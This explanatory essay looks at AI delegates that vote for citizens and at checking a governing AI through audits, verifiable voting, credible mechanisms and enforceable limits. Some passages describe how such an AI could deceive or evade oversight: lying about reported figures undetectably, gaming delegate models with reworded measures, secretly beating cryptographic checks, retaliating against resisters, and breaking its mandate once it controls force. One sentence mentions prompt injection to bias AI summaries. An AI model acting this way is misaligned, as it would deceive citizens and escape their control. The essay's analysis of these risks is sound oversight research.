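Some of the more cautious defenders of handover like the idea because elected representatives may be corrupt or out of touch, and citizens who vote on laws directly rarely have time to read them. A delegate that read every line would notice if a ballot measure with an appealing title gave most of its money to the group that wrote it. To train the delegate, a citizen might write essays, fill in a questionnaire, or name a columnist she likes and list their disagreements. The physicist César Hidalgo proposed a similar idea in 2018, called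 *augmented democracy*.

*Building Political Superintelligence* (2026), by the political economist Andrew Hall, makes delegates one part of a larger plan. Hall uses the term for tools that help people understand politics and act on it, not for a machine that settles political questions for them. Voters can't watch their representatives closely, so representatives can pursue their own ends. A tireless delegate could follow council meetings, warn a resident about decisions that affect her, file her comments and suggest how to vote. Most of these tasks leave the decision to her, but Hall also imagines delegates making policy alongside human supervisors. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) goes further, proposing delegates as a way to bring back direct democracy.

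### Which version of her should it represent?

"As she would vote" could refer to any of three views. A resident's *present view* is what she would say if asked today. Her *considered view* is the one she would reach after studying the question and debating it with others. Her *idealised view* is the one a wiser and better-informed version of her would hold.

Suppose the night nurse opposes a 4-euro road charge. A delegate that follows her present view votes no. One that follows her considered view votes yes, because it predicts that she would accept the charge once she learned that it would pay for night buses. One that follows her idealised view votes for 8 euros, because it concludes that a wiser nurse would care more about children with asthma than about her own commute. Defenders of handover want delegates to vote as people would if they were smarter, better informed and willing to negotiate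 for thousands of hours, which mixes the considered view with the idealised one.

In 2023, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a way to estimate people's considered views. Groups of people would deliberate on questions of value, and a language model would learn from the records. It could then simulate how such groups would deliberate on new questions. Leike mainly wanted to use this to give AI systems society's values. If a city used it to make policy, a simulated deliberation could bind the nurse even if none of the simulated participants resembled her.

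Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* in 2004 as a goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act where these idealised wishes agree. Critics doubt that they would agree, and point out that the result might seem alien or repugnant to people alive today.

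| What the delegate predicts | How she could check the prediction | What it means if she objects |
|---|---|---|
| Her present view | By answering the question herself | The delegate got her wrong |
| Her considered view | By studying and debating the question first | The delegate got her wrong, or she hasn't thought about it enough |
| Her idealised view | She can't | Perhaps only that she isn't ideal |

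Her consent therefore becomes weaker from row to row. Her "no" settles the matter when the delegate is meant to represent her present view, but a delegate meant to represent her idealised view can treat it as a mistake that a wiser version of her would not make. Her right to override the delegate then has no clear purpose.

The nurse could also do the reflecting herself. In *Democracy on Mars 3*, an AI talks voters through the contradictions in their thinking until they reach a considered opinion. She would then hold the view her delegate acts on. But this takes more of her time and gives the AI the same opportunities to steer her as any other long conversation.

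### How well models predict people

Researchers call a model of a particular person a *digital twin*. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the twin's task as answering new questions the way that person would, and notes that no set of data captures a person fully.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI twins of 1,052 American adults, who each filled in surveys and talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The 2024 version became known for reporting 85 per cent accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' attitudes. People often change their answers when asked again, so the researchers calculated this figure by dividing the twins' accuracy by how often people matched their own answers two weeks later. The twins therefore got fewer than 85 per cent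 of the answers right.

Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. Twins with both interview and survey data matched 72.8 per cent of people's answers, while people matched their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time, so the ratio is now about 92 per cent. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 59.3 per cent of the time, so the personal data added 13.5 points. In games with real money at stake, the data added nothing, and no twin predicted people's choices better than the group's average did. This matters for a vote on a road charge because the charge would also cost people money.

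Results were much weaker when researchers asked questions unlike those used to build the twins. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used twins built from real people's answers to more than 500 questions. In an earlier test on questions held back from the same survey, these twins had reached 72 per cent accuracy, which was 88 per cent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from politics to luxury goods.

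The researchers measured how close each twin came on the answer scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 83 per cent. The twins averaged 74.8 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for random answers and 74.6 per cent for twins given only 14 demographic facts. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship, so the twins' answers barely reflected the differences between people. By the researchers' rough calculation, surveying around ten people would have estimated the average answer as accurately as using all the twins.

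Park and colleagues checked whether their own twins had the same fault. Twins with only demographic data agreed more with a generic model than with the person they represented, as Peng and colleagues had found. Twins with interviews and surveys agreed more with the person (73 per cent) than with the generic model (64 per cent). Richer data and newer models therefore seem to help, but these twins answered a famous questionnaire whose typical answers a language model may already have learned in training.

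A delegate would face questions that no earlier survey covers. Suppose the city proposes to ban lorries from the ring road at night. The nurse's answer may depend on which arguments come up in the campaign, what her union says, and an exemption on page 14 of the proposal. Her twin may therefore have to predict an opinion she hasn't formed, whereas a twin that predicts her trust in the courts is inferring an opinion she already has.

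*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports the test closest to a delegate's job. It used data on volunteers who had chosen between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Models that had learned some of a volunteer's choices predicted her choices on other proposals. The predictions tended to be more accurate than assuming that she favoured everything in her own side's programme. This is encouraging, because a delegate that only repeated a party line would add little to existing elections, but the proposals used to test the models came from the same two programmes as those they had learned from.

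*Training AI to Govern for Us*, by Hall, Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, describes a small test in which thirty Stanford students trained AI agents to vote on ten shareholder proposals. The students had already voted on the proposals themselves. The agents matched their owners' votes 62 per cent of the time, and two agents matched all ten. Tossing a coin would match about half the votes, and guessing the most popular answer might match more.

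The agents then had to bargain over three divisive proposals, each with 100 tokens to buy and sell votes. Students could watch but not step in. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its owner cared about least and spent the proceeds on the other two, as he would have wanted. Another voted against all of its owner's preferences and gave no clear reason. Many agents paid for votes they already had. Most had learned which side their owners were on but not how strongly those owners felt, which a negotiator also needs to know.

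### When more accurate delegates get the result wrong

Delegates that are right 85 per cent of the time may be good enough for a large vote if their mistakes on each side roughly cancel out, which depends on whose votes they misread.

Suppose 51 per cent of residents support a measure and 49 per cent oppose it. If delegates misread 15 per cent of both groups, the measure gets 85 per cent of its supporters' votes and, by mistake, 15 per cent of its opponents':

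0.85 × 51 + 0.15 × 49 = 43.35 + 7.35 = 50.70

It still passes. Now suppose the delegates get better at reading opponents and misread only 10 per cent of them:

0.85 × 51 + 0.10 × 49 = 43.35 + 4.90 = 48.25

The measure fails although most residents want it and average accuracy has risen from 85 to about 87.5 per cent. When 15 per cent of supporters are misread, the measure fails if the error rate among opponents is below about 13.6 per cent, so a gap of less than one and a half points between the two error rates is enough to reverse the result.

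Errors of this kind do occur. In Park and colleagues' study, accuracy differed by 5.2 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups, though so did the consistency of people's own answers. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) asked Google's model to recommend a party to 6,022 Germans based on their policy preferences and priorities. The model recommended the far-right AfD to 29 per cent of them. A model built by experts recommended the party to 20 per cent, and only 15 per cent said they had voted for it. People choose parties for reasons other than policy, which may explain why the experts' figure is higher than the reported vote, but not why Gemini's is so much higher than the experts'.

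An auditor could ask a random sample of residents how they would vote and check whether the delegates' errors favour one side. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the smallest gap in error rates that would defeat this measure, she would need about 9,400 people on each side. With nearly that many people altogether, she could find out without the delegates that support is 51 per cent rather than 50. Delegates are therefore least useful in close votes.

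Delegates could still decide lopsided votes. If the city knew that delegates never misread more than 15 per cent of either side, a tally above 57.5 per cent would prove that a majority was in favour, and a tally below 42.5 per cent would prove that a majority was against. Residents would vote in person if the tally fell in between. The city could only estimate the 15 per cent limit from past votes, so the rule would be least reliable for a new kind of question.

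### Predicting a vote is not casting one

When a resident votes, she takes part in making a decision and shares responsibility for it. If the city could predict every ballot perfectly and cancelled the election, residents would get the same result but would not have made the decision. Low and Duys (2026), who built Habermolt, the public platform on which AI agents deliberate for their users, acknowledge a version of this objection in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*. They accept that learning what someone prefers is far from having a mandate to act for her.

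A citizen could authorise a model to speak for her by appointing it as her delegate, as a shareholder appoints a proxy. This is a good argument for the delegate if she chose it, knows what it may decide and can dismiss it. It doesn't justify a model that the city built from her records without asking her. It is also a weak argument for a delegate that follows an idealised version of her views, because she can't know what she is authorising.

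Another answer is to let delegates negotiate but not decide. In *constituency sized ai congress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, citizens' AI agents debate at superhuman speed to find the best compromises, and the citizens then vote on the results. However, citizens would have time to vote on only the most important decisions.

A delegate could also undermine the secret ballot. Secrecy discourages vote-buying because the buyer can't check how anyone voted. If a delegate stores its owner's instructions and a log of its votes, an employer or a violent husband could demand to see them.

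### One model behind many voices

Suppose 1,000 residents vote on a measure, 510 of them in favour, and delegates independently misread 15 per cent of the residents on each side. Random mistakes would defeat the measure more than a quarter of the time. With 100,000 residents and the same share in favour, they would almost never change the result. But if most delegates run on the same model, they may all make the same mistake, and adding more voters won't correct it.

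*Habermolt* offers some evidence that delegates sound alike. On a scale where 1 means as similar as possible, opinions that agents wrote from their stored notes averaged 0.745, while opinions they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Using a wider range of models may not help much, because agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on various models, were just as similar. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive either. These results are a reason to test for shared errors, but they don't prove that such errors exist, because only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews and people who write alike may still vote differently.

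Hall describes a case where the error clearly favoured one side. AI models advised left-wing voters in Japan to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website but had little access to newspapers or other parties' material. He also found that small changes in the wording of a shareholder proposal could easily reverse an AI's voting recommendation. A governing AI that drafts the city's measures could exploit this by testing different wordings on a copy of the delegates' model until one passed. If the governing AI ran on that model too, the city would come close to letting it approve its own proposals.

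Residents could also attack the system. Gudiño-Rosero studies how *prompt injection*, hiding instructions to the AI in what looks like an ordinary contribution, can push AI-written group statements towards one side. Detecting such text and training models to resist it can help, but a human delegate isn't vulnerable to this kind of attack.

### An override that few people use

The right to override is supposed to let residents correct these errors, but only 8 of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by Habermolt had ever revised one. Suppose the same share of residents checked their delegates on the 51 per cent measure and corrected every mistake. The error rate would fall from 15 to 13.7 per cent among supporters and from 10 to 9.1 per cent among opponents, and the measure would still fail, with 48.5 per cent.

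Low and Duys suspect that people don't bother to check when the outcome won't affect them, so residents might watch more closely if their delegates were voting on a road charge. But they would also have far more to check. On Habermolt, a correction changes only what the agent says in future, so the more deliberations an agent has already joined, the more earlier statements its user has to correct. The platform also can't tell whether a user is correcting a mistake or has changed her mind. Low and Duys tried emailing users the opinion they were most likely to disagree with, and found that getting people to come back was at least as hard as representing them accurately.

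They would like agents to recognise when they are only guessing. The city could require a delegate to abstain in such cases, or suspend it unless its owner had confirmed a few of its recent votes. Both rules would give less weight to an owner's silence, but they would also leave busy people, whom delegates are supposed to help, without representation.

### Opinions that don't exist yet

Hall and his students found that they often didn't know what they thought about a proposal. Sometimes the AI stated a principle that felt right once they read it, but at other times they felt they were letting it think for them. Hall compares this to the problem Edmund Burke raised in 1774, when he told his voters that a representative owes them his judgement and not just obedience. An AI that uses its own judgement where its owner has no opinion may replace her values with its own without her noticing.

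Deliberation is supposed to change people's minds as well as record their views. On Habermolt the agents do most of the arguing, and it is not yet known whether reading the outcome changes their owners' minds. Low and Duys also worry that people will lose the habit of reasoning with each other. Training a delegate may preserve some of that habit. The two students whose agents voted perfectly had pushed them hard, one by demanding the hardest questions and the other by asking the AI to attack his answers. But both students were arguing with a machine, and neither had to persuade a neighbour who would live with the result.

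Low and Duys reply that the alternative is often no participation, because most people never attend the meetings where others make decisions about their lives. That is a good argument for sending delegates to a consultation on the lorry ban that would otherwise attract forty people, but a much weaker one for replacing a referendum on the road charge, which most of the city would have argued about and voted on in person.

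## How can citizens check that the rules were followed?

A resident who votes directly avoids her delegate's mistakes, but she still depends on whoever counts the votes. If the governing AI collects the ballots, applies the rule and announces the result, she sees only her own ballot and the announcement. A city's promise of transparency could mean four things, and the city could do any one without the others. Suppose the AI exempts 500 residents from the road charge according to scores for medical need.

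| What the city does | How it could do only this | What a refused resident still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the rule | It prints a long formula but keeps the scores secret | Whether the AI applied the formula |
| Publishes the inputs | It lists every applicant's score but not how it chose among them | Why someone with a lower score got in |
| Proves that the output follows from the rule and the inputs | It posts a mathematical proof about a secret rule and secret scores | Whether the rule is one she could accept |
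| Makes the rule simple | It uses "highest scores first" but tells nobody | What the rule is |

If the city publishes both the rule and the scores, anyone can repeat the calculation, but they can also see who is ill. Economists and cryptographers have looked for ways to let people be just as sure the rule was followed while keeping their reports private.

### A cheat that nobody sees

In a *second-price auction*, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays, so she does best to bid what the item is worth to her, whatever the others bid. Suppose the city auctions a market stall this way and receives bids of 100 and 60 euros. The winner should pay 60. If the seller tells her that the other bid was 99 and charges her 99, she can't tell that the seller lied, because an honest auction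 could have produced the same price. The loser can't tell either, because he learns only that he lost.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call a cheat like this *safe*, because everything each bidder sees has an "innocent explanation". A mechanism is *credible* if its operator does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe cheat. Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who cheated a trusting elderly customer by charging him his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

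The pivotal mechanism has the same weakness. In the park example, the first of the three citizens owed a tax of 20, equal to the others' net loss. The AI could tell her the loss was 29 and collect 9 more. She would still come out 1 ahead, and the others' bills wouldn't change. The AI would have the same incentive to lie whether it planned to spend the money on a clinic or give it to its owner.

The three citizens could expose the AI by comparing their reports and bills, but only if all of them took part. Akbarpour and Li point out that if even one bidder in a second-price auction keeps his bid private, the auctioneer can still profit by lying about that bid. In a city of 100,000, somebody will refuse to share.

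Their main result is a trilemma about selling a single object. They consider auctions that earn the seller as much as she can expect and in which only the winner pays. Bidders' values are private, independent and drawn from the same distribution, which meets a standard regularity condition. No such auction can be all of the following:

- *static*, meaning that each bidder acts once, without knowing what the others have done;
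- *strategy-proof*, meaning that honesty is a dominant strategy;
- *credible*.

Each pair of properties leads to a familiar kind of auction. The second-price auction is static and strategy-proof. The *first-price auction*, in which the winner pays her own bid, is static and credible, but bidders gain by bidding less than the object is worth to them. The *ascending auction*, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, is strategy-proof and credible but takes many rounds. An auctioneer can invent rival bids in an ascending auction, but she risks driving away the real bidder and failing to sell. That risk deters her only if she has already set the most profitable minimum price. If she has set a lower one, she profits by faking bids up to the most profitable minimum.

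Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, show that even the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible if the seller privately knows her own cost, while an ascending auction can still be credible. A governing AI could be in the seller's position if it alone knew what a project costs.

The theorem covers only auctions, but the difficulty behind it affects many public decisions. The pivotal mechanism bases each citizen's tax on the others' reports, which only the AI sees. The city could publish all the reports, but citizens would lose privacy. It could charge people whatever they say the park is worth to them, but then they would understate it. It could also ask in stages. With two citizens, the AI can ask one to pay steadily more for the park while offering the other steadily less to go without it, until one of them gives up. Each knows the sum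 at stake before answering, so the AI can't change it afterwards. But taxpayers have to cover the shortfall, and the procedure doesn't extend easily to three or more people.

Suspicion can do harm even when nobody cheats. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) notes that bidders may stay away from an auction if the seller could cheat.

### When honesty is obviously best

A resident may not believe that honesty is in their interest, even if economists have proved it. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) therefore sets a higher standard. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at any point where another strategy first departs from it, the best result of departing is no better than the worst result of sticking to it. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if everyone has such a strategy.

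Suppose the market stall is worth 100 euros to a trader. In the sealed second-price auction, bidding 100 is her best choice, but to see that bidding 120 is no better, she has to compare the two bids for every amount her rival might offer. Without that comparison, 120 can look better, because a bid of 100 may lose and leave her with nothing, while a bid of 120 may win at a price of 10 and gain her 90. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) explains that an ascending auction makes this comparison unnecessary. When the price is 70, leaving gives her nothing, and staying until 100 gives her nothing at worst. Once the price passes 100, leaving gives her nothing, and staying can't give her more.

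The pivotal mechanism fails this test because the first citizen might gain nothing by being honest and might gain 30 by exaggerating. A posted road charge passes because a driver who values a trip at 6 euros and faces a charge of 4 knows she should pay without having to think about anyone else.

Obvious strategy-proofness also reduces how much people have to trust the operator. If the AI invents rival bids, the trader may pay an inflated price, but she should still stay in at 70 because bidding honestly remains her best strategy. *Private From Whom?* (2025) shows that the ascending auction also protects her privacy better than the sealed one. If she wins at 70, the AI never learns that she would have paid 100, so it can't use that figure against her next year.

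In Li's experiment, people bid closer to their true values in an ascending auction than in a sealed second-price auction. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021), in *Obviousness around the clock*, repeated it with extra formats and attributed almost all of the difference to the feedback people received rather than to bidding in stages. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) examines a format in which people submit a sealed bid and then watch a rising clock determine the result. Li's theory predicts no improvement because the clock doesn't change the rule, but adding the clock removed about half of the difference in honest bidding. A city might therefore help residents more by showing them how a rule treats their ballots than by replacing the rule, although an AI that runs the display could fake it.

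### Following a ballot to the count

*End-to-end verifiable voting* lets people check an election without trusting the computers that run it. Suppose residents vote on the road charge by phone.

1. *Cast as intended.* A resident chooses "yes". Her phone encrypts the ballot and shows a short code that identifies the encrypted version. She can now cast the ballot or challenge it. If she challenges it, the phone must reveal how it encrypted the ballot, and she checks on another device that it says "yes". She then discards that ballot and starts again. The phone can't know in advance which ballots she will challenge. If phones altered 1 ballot in 20 and 100 residents each challenged one at random, there would be less than a 1 per cent chance that they all missed the fraud.
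2. *Recorded as cast.* The city posts all the encrypted ballots on a public board, and she looks for her code.
3. *Counted as recorded.* The encryption lets anyone add up the ballots without opening them. Trustees who hold the key decrypt only the total and publish a proof that they did so correctly. Residents can check the proof with software of their choice.

The key needs protection from both theft and loss. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) used a system of this kind, called Helios, for its 2025 board election. Three trustees each held part of the key, and all three parts were needed to reveal the result. Schneier recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his part, so nobody could read the result. According to Turner on the news site Digit, Yung resigned as trustee, and the association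 replaced him, reran the election, and changed the system to require any two of the three parts.

heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers had evidently worried more about trustees colluding than about locking themselves out. If each trustee has a 2 per cent chance of losing a key, an election that needs all three fails about 6 per cent of the time, and one that needs any two fails about 0.1 per cent of the time. But two dishonest trustees can then read everyone's vote. If the governing AI looks after all the keys for convenience, there is really only one trustee.

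### Checking paper with a random sample

Paper ballots allow a check that needs no cryptography. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials draw ballots at random until they have strong enough evidence for the announced result. If they never do, they count every ballot by hand. If the announced result is wrong, the audit has at least an agreed chance, such as 95 per cent, of revealing the error.

Suppose the AI announces that 55 per cent voted for the charge. The auditor starts with the number 1, multiplies it by 1.1 for each "yes" she draws and by 0.9 for each "no", and accepts the result if the number reaches 20. If residents had really split evenly, each draw would leave the number unchanged on average:

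0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1

It would then have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, and a smaller chance if the charge had lost. If the announcement is right, she will need about 600 ballots on average, almost regardless of the city's size.

For a 51 per cent result, the same method (with multipliers of 1.02 and 0.98) takes about 15,000 ballots. She can avoid most of this work by comparing each paper ballot she draws with the AI's record of it. To turn a tie or a defeat into a 51 per cent win, the AI must have misrecorded at least 1 ballot in 100. In that case, the chance that 300 randomly drawn ballots would all match its records is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent, so 300 matching ballots are enough.

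For the audit to work, residents must have marked the paper records themselves, and the AI must be unable to predict which ones will be drawn. Officials often roll dice in public to make the draw unpredictable. If residents give their views only by talking to the AI, the auditor has no independent record to compare with the AI's.

Decisions that leave no ballots to recount may still be easy to audit if only a few people need to share their results to expose a breach. If the AI reversed a vote of 51,000 to 49,000, about 50,000 "yes" voters would have to come forward to prove it. For the medical exemptions, one or two residents might be enough. *Allocating with Priorities and Quotas* (2022) describes publishing cut-offs as a natural way to audit such allocations. If the AI gives 62 as the lowest successful score, a resident who was refused with 70 knows immediately that it broke the rule. If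 it claims that the cut-off was 72, she has no grounds for complaint until she meets someone who received an exemption with 65.

### Proving that a hidden rule was followed

A city sometimes has good reason to hide a rule, such as a secret maximum price for a bridge contract. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) describes how Goethe tried to find out what a publisher would pay for one of his poems. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer, who leaked it, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount.

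Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. You answer correctly 20 times in a row, which you would have less than a one in a million chance of doing by guessing. He is now convinced, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

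Their protocol works as follows.

1. The designer publishes a string of numbers that fixes the rule without revealing it, and proves that the rule has certain properties, such as that honesty pays and nobody loses by taking part.
2. Participants report their types.
3. The designer announces the outcome and proves that the fixed rule produces it from those reports.

The designer could prove other properties, such as that no driver pays more than 8 euros. But hiding a rule that binds citizens is hard to justify, because they can't debate the rule if they can't see it, and the proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to ask about. A city would more often want to publish the rule and hide the reports. The AI could then prove to the first citizen that her park tax is 20 without showing her what the other two citizens reported.

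Akbarpour and Li note that auctioneers could use such proofs, but warn that the infrastructure is costly and that bidders have to be persuaded it works. The operator might also invent participants. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) describes an earlier two-round cryptographic auction that is strategy-proof and credible only if very high valuations are sufficiently rare. For public decisions, a published list of residents would make invented participants easier to catch.

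Another difficulty is that a governing AI might be able to cheat and still pass the check. Canetti and colleagues guarantee that a cheating designer will almost certainly fail, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe and that the designer doesn't have exceptional computing power. These assumptions are reasonable for a publisher or a ministry, but an AI much better at mathematics than any human might find an easier way to solve these problems and keep it secret.

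### When proof helps a bully

A resident who can prove to herself how she voted may also be able to prove it to an employer who has threatened to sack her. If her phone gives her the secret numbers it used to encrypt her ballot, he can demand them and check her vote. This is why Helios-style systems make voters discard any ballot they have opened for checking.

Withholding receipts doesn't stop an employer from ordering a voter not to vote, making her submit a random ballot, or taking her voting key and voting in her place. In *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005), Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson proposed a stronger standard, *coercion resistance*. They define it by a game in which a coin flip decides how a threatened voter behaves.

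- On heads, she resists. She votes as she wishes and gives the coercer a fake key.
- On tails, she gives in. She hands over her real key and doesn't vote.

The coercer can use the key and study everything the election makes public before he guesses how the coin fell. The system is coercion-resistant if his guess is at most negligibly more likely to be right than it would be in an ideal election where he saw only the final totals. The definition has to allow for what he learns from the totals, because they can reveal what a voter did. For example, if he knows that exactly 100 other people will vote and the total is 101, he knows that she voted.

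One voting system gives each voter a secret credential when she registers and lets her make fakes that look real. Ballots cast with fakes appear on the public board like any others. The officials who count the votes shuffle the encrypted ballots, compare the hidden credentials with the electoral roll, and drop the ballots cast with fakes without learning who cast what. A voter can therefore give a coercer a fake, watch him vote with it, and later cast her real ballot.

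This protection works only if she receives her credential privately, perhaps by post, and votes through a channel that hides whether she took part. Most of the officials must also be honest, and the coercer must not be able to watch her all the time. The work of counting grows with the square of the number of voters, so Juels and colleagues considered their system practical only for small elections. Anyone can check the total, but they left for future work a way for a voter to confirm that her own ballot was counted. Estonia uses a simpler defence. People who vote online can vote again, and only the last vote counts.

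If the coercer is the governing AI, someone else has to run the registration and issue the credentials, because the AI could recognise the fake ones if it had issued them.

Written opinions are harder to protect from coercion than votes. Juels and colleagues exclude write-in candidates because a coercer could order someone to write in a random string of letters and look for it in the published results. Similarly, an employer could tell a worker to oppose the charge in her letter to the city and to include an odd phrase. If the city published the letters so that people could check the AI's summary, the employer could search for the phrase.

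### What a correct count can't settle

Running a language model is a calculation, so in principle the AI could prove that a particular model produced a particular summary from residents' letters. It couldn't prove that the summary was fair, because nobody has defined fairness as a calculation. An auditor could draw 60 letters at random and ask their writers whether the summary included their main point. If the summary left out the main point of 1 writer in 20, the auditor would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such writer. She would then have to judge whether the omission was unfair or the point was minor enough to leave out. The writers' answers might also be unreliable, since a persuasive summary can convince people that it says what they meant.

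These tools also can't show that the city chose a good voting rule. When 100 residents ranked a road charge, bus lanes and doing nothing, three common voting rules produced three different winners. The AI could use whichever rule it preferred and still give residents a valid proof that it had counted their votes correctly.

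## What would hold the AI to its limits if it could break them?

An audit can prove that the AI has charged drivers 9 euros under an 8-euro cap, but it can't make the AI lower the charge. Somebody has to be able to make the AI stop, and the AI has to expect that they will. Human rulers pose the same problem, since a king with an army can ignore a constitution whenever he likes. Political scientists and economists have tried to explain why some kings obey one anyway.

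### A line that both groups can see

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats policing a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) assigns numerical payoffs to a game based on Weingast's. A ruler faces two groups, A and B. He can respect both, take from both, or take from one and give the other a share. Each group then decides whether to resist, and he loses power only if both do. The table lists the payoffs to the ruler, A and B, in that order.

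| What the ruler does | Nobody resists | Only A resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respects both groups | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from A and shares with B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 0, 7, 7 |

If the ruler takes from both groups, each gets 7 if they resist together, 2 if it gives in, and 1 if it resists alone, so each will resist only if it expects the other to. Taking only from group A is safer for the ruler, because group B gets 9 if it keeps quiet and only 7 if it helps A. The city's AI could take from one group in this way by charging drivers from the eastern suburbs 20 euros and spending the money on free buses in the west.

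B may behave differently if the game continues. Suppose both groups expect that if either ever fails to resist, they will never resist together again, and the ruler will take from both. Over three years, B gets 9 + 2 + 2 = 13 by accepting the bribe and 7 + 8 + 8 = 23 by resisting. B does better to resist as long as it values next year's payoff at more than a quarter of this year's.

This works only if the groups agree on what counts as an abuse, and a constitution can help them agree. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) argues that law can coordinate punishment by ordinary people, even without a central enforcer, if it is clear, open and stable. Everyone in the city can see that 9 euros breaches an 8-euro cap, and knows that everyone else can see it too. If the constitution required only an "affordable" charge, western residents could persuade themselves that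 the east could afford 20 euros.

Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, add that a constitution lasts longer if it lowers the stakes of politics, presumably because people who have less to lose in a vote have less reason to break the rules. Still, Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within sixteen years.

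Cason and Mui's experiments, in which students played the game for money, suggest that resistance is hard to organise. When the computer reshuffled the players every round, rulers took from at least one group about 92 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 67 per cent when the same three people stayed together for 50 rounds, and to 44 per cent when the two groups could also tell each other privately whether they meant to resist.

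One reason repetition helped so little is that rulers can retaliate. In one version of the experiment, a bribed group resisted alone in the first round nine times, and in eight of those cases the ruler then took from that group instead. Joint resistance became more common when the software hid which player had resisted. A governing AI that ran the city's messaging services or knew who had signed each petition would be much better placed to retaliate than these rulers were. Citizens would need a way to communicate that the AI could neither monitor nor shut down.

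### Followers who can desert

Rulers also depend on the people who carry out their orders. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a ruler who must fight off challengers who turn up at random. He needs captains to help him and promises to pay them after they win, but once he is safe, he is tempted not to.

Suppose the ruler collects 90 a year, faces a challenger every five years on average, and discounts future income by 5 per cent a year. He has ten captains, as does every challenger, and his chance of winning is his share of the captains on the field. Each captain will fight only if he expects to be paid at least 3 a year. If the ruler pays all ten, he keeps 60 a year, and his future income is worth about 400 today. If he quietly stops paying three of them, he keeps 69 a year but is slightly more likely to lose his next battle.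 His future income is then worth about 412, so he gains by cheating.

If the captains meet regularly at court, they can all desert the ruler when he cheats one of them. Keeping the full 90 until the next challenger arrived would be worth only 360 to him, so he does better to pay everyone. Captains who foresee this will join him only if they can share what they know, so he benefits from creating a court, even though it lets them bring him down.

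The court protects the captains, though, and Myerson says explicitly that the essential contract is between the leader and his supporters, not between him and the people. Ordinary citizens benefit only if the ruler needs the support of many of them. A governing AI's captains would be the officials who carry out its decisions, the engineers who maintain it and the people who run its data centres. If they would stop work when the AI broke its mandate, it would have a reason to keep to that mandate.

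### When a ruler needs nobody

In *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), Dean Ball argues that political power has always depended on soldiers and police willing to obey and taxpayers willing to pay, and that AI may remove this dependence. Autonomous weapons could let a state use force without soldiers, data centres could supply its revenue, and AI could automate much of its bureaucracy. Ball's title comes from James Madison, who doubted that written limits alone could restrain power.

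In the game above, automated force would change the last column. If the ruler's machines can defeat both groups together, he keeps his 12 when he takes from both, and each group gets 1 for resisting instead of 2 for giving in. Everyone can still see that he has crossed the line, but nobody gains by resisting. In the other model, the ruler could dismiss his captains and would not need a court. Revenue from data centres would work like the natural resources in Myerson's earlier model, which let a ruler do without investors and keep absolute power.

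Ball writes about what may happen soon. Automated armies will need people to make their chips and repair their power lines until machines can do that too. The argument applies to human rulers at least as much as to AI ones, and Ball worries most that a small group of people will use AI to dominate everyone else. He adds that people could lose their say even if elections continue.

The most important question about a governing AI is therefore what it controls. An AI that sets road charges but controls no police, bank accounts or power stations depends on people who can refuse to collect the money. The simplest protection is to keep force and revenue out of the AI's control, as long as they aren't controlled instead by a few people with automated armies of their own. If force has been automated anyway, the city or country needs another check to replace soldiers who could refuse an order.

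### Substitutes for the disobedient soldier

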